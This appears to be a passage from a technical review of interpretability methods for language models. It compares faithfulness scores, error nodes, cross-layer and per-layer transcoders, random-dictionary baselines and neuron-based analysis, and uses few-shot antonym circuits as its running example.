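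| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | Ordinary text | No | Attention; no error nodes | About 88 active features per token | Same top token on about 50% of prompts |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | One example prompt | No | Attention patterns; all error nodes | One graph | 0.80 completeness, 0.61 replacement |

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The last column mixes three quantities that cannot be converted into one another. Faithfulness is a share of the model's performance on some metric, the top-token figure is a share of prompts, and the two graph scores are shares of the influence inside a graph.

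The faithfulness scores aren't comparable with each other either. Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced nodes left out of the circuit with zero, while the others replaced them with averages. The circuits also leave different amounts of the model running as normal, and a "node" can be a feature at one position or a feature summed over every arrow token in the prompt.

The metric matters at least as much. Kharlapenko and colleagues built their circuits around the log-probability of the correct answers. To invent a case, suppose the full model gives the correct answer an average log-probability of −0.5, and the empty circuit gives it −12. If the faithfulness test uses this metric, a circuit that scores 0.6 is at

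$$-12 + 0.6 \times 11.5 = -5.1$$

That is a probability of about 61% for the full model and 0.6% for the circuit. The circuit could therefore score 0.6 yet rarely produce "slow" after "fast →". The agreement tests compare a right verb form with a wrong one, so a score of 0.6 would mean something quite different there.

Steering results vary for similar reasons. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied the same steering test, from work on how models plan poetry, to several open models and cross-layer transcoders. It measured how many times more likely the intended outcome became after steering. The best ratio for each combination of model and transcoder varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and the ranking followed the transcoder, not the model. In one combination, steering made the intended outcome 33,860 times more likely, but its probability was still only 0.9%.

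### Averages that hide failures

In the Gemma 2 2B experiment, the model had to continue prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83 across 50,538 prompts, but many individual prompts had scores far outside the range from 0 to 1.

Most of these outliers came from prompts where the model gave the two verb forms similar probabilities. Calculating faithfulness involves dividing by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit, which is close to zero on such prompts.

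| | Full model | Empty circuit | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine confident prompts | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| One uncertain prompt | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |

The circuit does poorly on nine of the ten prompts, but its mean faithfulness score is 1.36, above the score of 1 for perfect reproduction.

The researchers then kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb, and mean faithfulness fell to 0.53. Hardly any prompts scored near this mean, because the scores now formed two groups. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

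This doesn't show that the earlier published scores are inflated. Marks and colleagues calculate faithfulness by averaging the metric over all prompts before dividing, which gives 0.43 in the invented example. The Gemma 2 2B researchers also chose their nodes with attribution patching, whereas Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients. The Gemma 2 2B researchers make no claim about the original result.

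The split between successes and failures is more worrying, because averaging first would hide it too. The few-shot score of 0.6 is an average over tasks and prompts. An antonym circuit could work when the examples are adjectives, fail when they are verbs, and still have a respectable average.

### Why a worse dictionary can give a better-looking circuit

Marks and colleagues included error nodes because their method places SAEs throughout the model, and without these nodes the small reconstruction errors add up until the model stops working.

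*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report from 2025, describes how including error nodes in circuits creates a bad incentive. Without error nodes, a better dictionary gives a more faithful circuit of a given size. Including them can make a worse dictionary seem better, because the error counts as a single node however much it contains. If a dictionary reconstructs nothing, the whole activation is left in the error node, so a circuit made entirely of error nodes would have a perfect faithfulness score but no interpretable features.

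Marks and colleagues observed that circuits built with better SAEs attributed a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes, and they suggested using this share as a measure of SAE quality. Reporting it alongside the faithfulness score would show when a circuit scores well only because its dictionary is poor.

Some evidence also suggests that the features in their own circuits contributed to the behaviour. Removing only a few features eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error node left in place. The error nodes alone were therefore not enough for the task, although in Pythia-70M the errors made up only 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

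### Removing the error nodes

The errors strongly affect the model's behaviour. In the Gemma 2 2B experiment, faithfulness fell to 0.13 when the researchers replaced the last token's residual-stream error nodes in all but the final two layers with their averages. As in Pythia-70M, removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs reduced faithfulness much less.

The error nodes must contain some information about whether the subject is singular or plural, because when the researchers gave them the values they have on a prompt with the other kind of subject, the model shifted towards the other verb form. It therefore seems unlikely that the earlier edit had its effect only by putting the model in a state it never normally reaches.

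The researchers removed the error nodes again, but restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values. This brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.75–0.85. Much of what the errors contribute therefore seems to end up in features the SAEs capture, such as one for plural subjects.

The researchers suspect that the model builds these features gradually, and that a single layer's SAE doesn't detect the partly built versions. The errors could equally contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. To find out, the researchers tried to train a dictionary spanning several layers, but it did not train well enough to be usable.

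For a few-shot circuit, this could mean that the antonym execution feature is easy to read at layer 12, but some of the steps that produce it are hidden in the errors of earlier layers. This is only an analogy, because subject-verb agreement is a much simpler task and involves no examples.

Another result from the same experiment bears on what the errors might contain in few-shot prompts. Setting groups of neighbouring error nodes to zero did more harm than setting them to their averages, but for features the choice made little difference. The researchers treat this as rough evidence that the errors hold information shared by all the prompts for a task, which averages preserve. (Their results were not entirely consistent. With features restored in later layers, zeros did less harm than averages.)

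If the error nodes in antonym prompts hold part of the task information, a circuit that keeps them could produce antonyms without relying on the features researchers labelled "antonym".

### Four SAEs and no error nodes

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* avoids error nodes by using only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream. Four reconstructions introduce much less error than a hundred, and the model still performs well without any correction. Because later layers depend only on the residual stream, everything they use has to pass through the features at these points.

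The researchers also chose features differently, by training an on-off switch for each feature at each token position instead of scoring each feature separately and applying a threshold. Training pushed as many switches as possible to "off" while keeping the circuit's preference for the right answer close to the full model's. This method can find features that matter only in combination.

The switches gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients for the same number of features on all four tasks tested. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. Integrated gradients never reached 50% on a task about Python dictionaries.

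Like task vector cleaning, this training might select features that the model doesn't normally use. To check, the researchers took a 55-node agreement circuit and removed five random sets of 14 nodes from both the circuit and the full model. Many of the effects were similar in the two cases. Removing all 55 nodes from the full model eliminated its preference for the right verb.

In the Python task, the model sees a dictionary of names and ages, then a request for one person's age. It should predict the age, or an error message if the name isn't among the keys. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, whether or not the repeated word was a key. The researchers therefore built a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value, so that looking up "Ethan" should fail. The full model assigned a probability of 66% to "1", the start of an age, and only 8% to the error message. One successful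 example is limited evidence, but predicting a mistake in the full model is a harder test of the circuit than a faithfulness score.

The design cannot show how or when the model computes anything, because about ten ordinary layers separate each SAE from the next and the circuit contains only what is present at the four SAEs. The researchers acknowledge this and found a second drawback when testing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Every name that might be the answer needs its own feature in all four SAEs, even if the layers in between only pass it along. The circuits for this task were large and hard to analyse.

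The gaps between SAEs are a serious limitation for few-shot prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied detection and execution features in neighbouring layers. With SAEs ten layers apart, the step from "cold" to the final arrow could happen entirely between two of them. A researcher would then see that the antonym feature is necessary, but not how the examples activated it. None of the four tasks was few-shot, so it's also unknown how many features a few-shot task would need.

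### What is in the error?

An SAE's error could be mostly features that a larger dictionary would learn, or it could be something that no dictionary of this kind can capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to tell these apart. They split the error into two parts:

$$\varepsilon(x) = Bx + n(x)$$

Here $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the original activation $x$, and $n(x)$ is the part of the error that $Bx$ doesn't predict. They call $Bx$ the linear error and $n(x)$ the nonlinear error.

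A single missing feature illustrates the reason for the split. Suppose the SAE has no feature for some unit vector $u$. It then loses the part of $x$ along $u$, which is $(u \cdot x)\,u$. This is a linear function of $x$, so $B$ can learn it. Encoder mistakes, such as leaving out a feature because its activation was just under the threshold, aren't generally linear in $x$.

Engels and colleagues tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE and the layer. The size of the error was more predictable, at 70–95%. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

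The linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers studied, the nonlinear part stayed about the same as long as the number of active features per token didn't change, so a larger dictionary would remove only some of the error there. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly as dictionaries grew.

They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer undiscovered features, but they don't show that it contains none.

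When the researchers put reconstructions into the model, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both contributed to the rise in prediction loss, roughly in proportion to their size. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, the search method that Kharlapenko's group had tried on task vectors, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Features from the previous layer's components could predict up to about 10% of the total error. A circuit could therefore connect an error node to some earlier features, but most of the error would remain unexplained.

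Nobody seems to have applied this split between linear and nonlinear error to the agreement experiment. If restoring only the linear part of the errors also restored the model's choice of verb, that would suggest that the dictionaries are missing features and that better ones could help. If only the nonlinear part mattered, better dictionaries would be much less likely to help.

It's also unclear how well these figures apply to few-shot prompts. Engels and colleagues used general text and excluded the first 200 tokens of each passage, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. A prompt with 16 short examples falls entirely within the excluded range, so its errors might be smaller. But a column of word pairs joined by arrows is unusual text, and an SAE trained on ordinary text may reconstruct it poorly.

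Ameisen and colleagues give an example of an attribution graph failing on unusual text. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, using some scrambled words and random capitals in the request. The model refused. Almost every node in the graph on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

### How closely do replacement models match?

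Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without error nodes to find out how much of the behaviour the features reproduce by themselves. This is a demanding test because a mistake in one layer affects all the layers after it.

When the study's largest cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the prompts. To leave out easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match would presumably be better on text in general. Attention ran as usual, so the test covers only the replacement of the MLPs.

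This transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7%. The graphs of the more capable model are therefore based on a less accurate reconstruction.

The completeness of 0.80 and replacement score of 0.61 in the table come from only one example graph. For the same prompt, per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores are far apart even though the two kinds of transcoder explain almost the same share of the inputs to each node.

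Path length probably explains much of the gap, because the replacement score counts only complete paths from the prompt to the output. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of a two-step path and 41% of a four-step path. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Some of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage therefore comes from its shorter paths, which may skip steps that the original model performs.

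Pruning reduces the scores further. The graph for one acronym prompt had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The published diagrams are often simpler still, because the researchers leave out parts they consider uninteresting. They don't score these simplified versions.

### Newer results for open transcoders

Researchers who study few-shot prompts on open models will mostly use released transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) evaluated 13 of them for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They distinguish reconstruction (how closely a transcoder imitates each MLP's output) from replacement (how closely the whole model's predictions match the original model's once transcoders replace the MLPs).

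Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoders with the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer. Used directly, the neurons did badly at both reconstruction and matching the original model's predictions, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. With a trained linear correction for each layer's output, the neurons matched the predictions better than the transcoders did, but the neurons' reconstruction was still considerably worse.

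A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a closer match to the model's behaviour. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently has little effect on predictions. The comparison may favour the neurons, though, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions.

With 10 to 100 active features per token, Google's transcoders had higher replacement scores for attribution graphs than the neurons did, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not.

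Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. For Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of this similarity came from transcoder features that closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

Those remaining features also depend heavily on the random values from which training starts. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in these values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other transcoder, and these accounted for 13.7% of feature activity. A few-shot circuit built with one transcoder might therefore contain many features that a second training run would not reproduce.

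Graph scores can also be a poor guide to which features a model depends on. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders to study how Qwen 3 models store facts from conversations and retrieve them later. The researchers zeroed the features responsible for 80% of the attribution in both steps. Recall of facts fell from 90% to 24% in the 8-billion-parameter model but rose slightly, from 92% to 97%, in the 14-billion-parameter model. They think the larger model spreads the computation over more features.

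The released transcoders would make a similar test on few-shot prompts fairly easy. One could replace the MLPs in Gemma or Qwen with them, leave out the error nodes, and measure accuracy on antonyms with zero, one, four and sixteen examples. If accuracy rose with the number of examples about as quickly as in the original model, the features would preserve most of what the MLPs contribute to in-context learning.

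## Could a readable circuit misdescribe the model?

Even if transcoders passed the test just described, and accuracy on antonyms rose with the number of examples exactly as it does in the original model, the replacement could still reach "slow" through steps that the original doesn't take. When a circuit omits part of the computation, a low faithfulness score or large error nodes will often reveal the omission, but a circuit that reaches the right output through different steps can have a perfect score and no error.

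### A transcoder that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this in a tiny network. The researchers set its weights by hand, so they knew exactly what it computes: (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

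$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1. If they match, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight of its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of these each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A per-layer transcoder also had perfect reconstruction, but its second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

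The two circuits predict different effects of interventions. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, e, g and i are all 1. If a researcher then sets e to zero between the layers, the real network's output drops to 0. The cross-layer circuit has no link from e to i, so it predicts an output of 1.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In the usual version, the penalty for a feature depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a penalty of $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of $N$. For four layers, the penalties are 2 and 4. In transcoders that instead limit the number of active features, extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit. The researchers suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, which would remove the difference in penalty, but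 they had not tried it. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

A lookup table can be small when there are only 16 inputs, so the toy network can't show how often this happens in language models. The researchers looked for signs of it in two language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders with matched training had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but it built up steadily across layers in per-layer graphs. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

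Gemma 2 2B continues a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph for this completion included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with features for "sell" and related words. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and mostly linked the answer to features in the first two layers for individual tokens. The per-layer graph suggests that the model uses general grammar and adds a memorised correction, while the cross-layer graph suggests that it has simply memorised the text.

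The verb features seem to be real. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. Still, nobody knows the true circuit here, and the researchers accept that it could be the per-layer transcoders that add a step.

### What would this do to the antonym circuit?

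A cross-layer transcoder replaces only MLPs, which can't move information between tokens. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", information from "cold" can reach the final arrow only through attention. The replacement therefore couldn't merge the whole circuit into one step, but it could remove most of what makes the detection-and-execution account interesting.

At "cold", an early feature could write directly to the MLP outputs of many later layers, so a separate feature for "completes a pair of opposites" would be unnecessary. At the arrow, once attention has delivered the information, a single feature could write "slow" without any general feature for producing an opposite. The graph would then run from "hot" and "cold" to "slow" through a few word-specific features. A reader might conclude that the model had memorised associations between words, even if it actually detects a relation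 and then applies it.

Kharlapenko and colleagues used SAEs and per-layer transcoders, so their circuit avoids this bias. Their ablation of detection features is also close to the test the cross-layer paper recommends, which is to break the link between two steps in the original model and check whether the later step fails.

Per-layer tools can go wrong in the opposite way, by splitting one signal that persists across layers into several apparent steps. The cross-layer paper suggests checking for this by comparing the directions that layers write in. If an early layer's direction is nearly at right angles to the later feature's, the early layer is probably computing something distinct, not just strengthening the same signal.

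Even with perfect features, some of the links between them could be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features that never interact in practice can have a large weight between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. An attribution graph avoids these cases because it includes only features active on its prompt. Anyone reading a general antonym circuit from the weights alone would have to rule out these misleading weights.

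### How well do random dictionaries do?

Circuits also depend on their features being meaningful units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this first on artificial data. They generated 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

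For real models, where nobody knows the true features, they trained SAEs with parts fixed at random values:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- The frozen encoder has random directions for deciding when a feature is active, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each feature direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

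These are the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The aim of the editing test is to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing the language it says people speak there. The researchers also had a language model label features and then use the labels to predict where each feature would be active. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

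Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

The main comparison uses the best baseline on each test, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. Across several layers, models and types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs each, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

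The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ to a real feature at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start will almost never have a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, but this doesn't rule out a useful partial match. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.681, though even that limit allows a similarity of 0.31.

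Noise in the tests may explain some of the ties. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran standard tests repeatedly on one unchanged SAE. On the concept test in the table, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 to count as reliably different. The trained SAE scores 0.029 higher than the frozen decoder, but the table's scores are averages, so the threshold applies only roughly. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect differences of about 0.004. Running the frozen baselines on it would give a fairer comparison.

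Other studies found that training makes a clear difference on some measures. *SAE-Audit* (2026) scored features on passages written to fit a different feature's label. Features from a random dictionary and single entries of the residual stream scored 36–66% because they were active on almost any text. Trained SAE features scored 2–4%, so their labels were far more specific.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs for a trained GPT-2 with SAEs for an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Both could produce readable features, but those from the random model did not recur when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different starting point. Recurrence is therefore a better sign than readability that a feature reflects something the model learned. Features from trained models do not always recur either. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features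 had a match in a second training run when the dictionary had 512 entries, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768.

### Which few-shot results depend on the dictionary?

Feature labels are weakened the most as evidence. Kharlapenko and colleagues' antonym feature is active on "both import and domestic", which seemed good evidence that the SAE had found a unit the model uses. That evidence is weaker if SAEs with partly random features can also have readable labels. Steering with single features is also somewhat weaker evidence, because the frozen dictionaries retained much of their ability to edit facts.

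Task vector cleaning can also misdescribe the model because it optimises the feature weights. A random dictionary with more entries than the model has dimensions can build almost any vector by combining enough entries. The informative test is whether it takes fewer features from a trained dictionary than from a random one to make the model produce antonyms.

The best correlation Demircan and colleagues found between a feature and a learning algorithm's error may be partly luck. Searching as many random dictionaries as they searched trained ones would show how much. Their ablation results are more secure, because removing the feature changed the model's choices.

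The link from detection to execution is harder to dismiss. Removing one direction at the output tokens mainly reduced the matching execution feature at the arrows, so the original model must contain some task-specific dependence between those positions. The results with random dictionaries don't weaken the evidence for that dependence, but they leave open whether the chosen directions are the model's own units or only overlap with them. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, so their numbers may not apply to the MLP part of the circuit.

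Results that use no dictionary are unaffected. Todd and colleagues derived function vectors from whole attention heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads directly, and Bakalova and colleagues blocked routes between tokens. These studies support the broad account that the examples' output tokens pass task information to the final position.

### Could researchers study neurons instead?

Neurons are part of the model, so a circuit made of them can't contain a step that is an artifact of a separately trained dictionary. Arora and colleagues argued that circuits made of neurons could be sparse. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) later made the much broader claim that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly.

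Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparently mixed neurons seem to have started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

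The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis, and its 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provided more systematic evidence from a model that splits its MLPs into many "experts" and uses only a few of them on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, although the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier.

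Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still serve different purposes in different prompts, so this result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

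They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. The antonym step could similarly depend on many readable neurons that each contribute a little.

The best argument for dictionaries is that they leave researchers fewer units to examine. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the 2.9% loss limit to 23 open models. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, counting an expert that runs on every token raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. As models grow, the share of neurons they need falls but the number rises, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 to about 286,000 in the largest. By comparison, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token, though it left more than a fifth of the MLP output unexplained. A circuit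 for one behaviour needs only some of the neurons counted here, but a researcher still has to find and group them.

Neurons also cover only the MLPs. When a head attends to "cold", it reads a residual stream that contains the combined output of many neurons and earlier heads. The detection feature is a single direction in that sum and may not correspond to any single neuron. Few-shot prompting relies heavily on attention, so researchers probably need some description of the residual stream even if neurons turn out to be the best units for MLPs.

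Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering with single neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods. Dictionaries may therefore be unnecessary for controlling a model, but the case for them is stronger when the goal is to describe how information from the examples reaches the answer.

### What would a decisive test look like?

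Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They argue that researchers should test each explanation against an explicit alternative. For antonyms, the alternative to detection followed by execution is a shortcut in which early features on "cold" lead to "slow" without either step. The two accounts predict different results when researchers intervene in the original model:

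| Intervention | Detection then execution | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the detection feature at "cold" and "small" | The execution feature weakens and accuracy falls | Little change |
| Remove the execution feature at the arrow | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Remove detection, then restore execution to its normal value | Accuracy largely recovers | No loss to recover |

Removing the detection feature could lower accuracy through unrelated damage, and the third intervention helps check for this. If restoring the execution feature recovers most of the lost accuracy, the effect probably passed through that feature. If accuracy doesn't change in the first two rows, the result would be harder to interpret because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a model with redundant pathways may still perform the task without a feature it normally uses.

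Kharlapenko and colleagues have done part of the first intervention. A full version would also measure accuracy and let attention respond.

A random-dictionary baseline would repeat the whole procedure, including the search for features, with frozen SAEs at the same layers. If the random versions produced equally small circuits with equally task-specific effects, there would be no reason to treat the trained features as special. Korznikov and colleagues have used such baselines in general SAE tests. For in-context tasks, Hoang and colleagues drew their random controls from the same trained dictionary as the selected features. Their results therefore show that the selected features matter more than others in that dictionary, but not that the dictionary beats a random one.

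Researchers should also repeat the analysis with a second training run, another type of dictionary, and neurons. The individual features need not match, but the circuits should have the same important tokens, number of steps, and intervention effects. Results so far are mixed. Hoang and colleagues' three SAE types gave very different ablation results on copying, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found few matching features between training runs of large transcoders.

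Finally, a circuit should predict what the model does on prompts unlike those used to find it. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested their circuits on fresh prompts, but with the same tasks and format. A harder test would be to fix the antonym circuit in advance, then use it to predict which answers change when the examples are verbs, when a colon replaces the arrow, or when half the pairs are synonyms. The best precedent is the Python-dictionary circuit in Gemma 9B, which helped researchers predict a mistake by the full model, though on a prompt with no worked examples.
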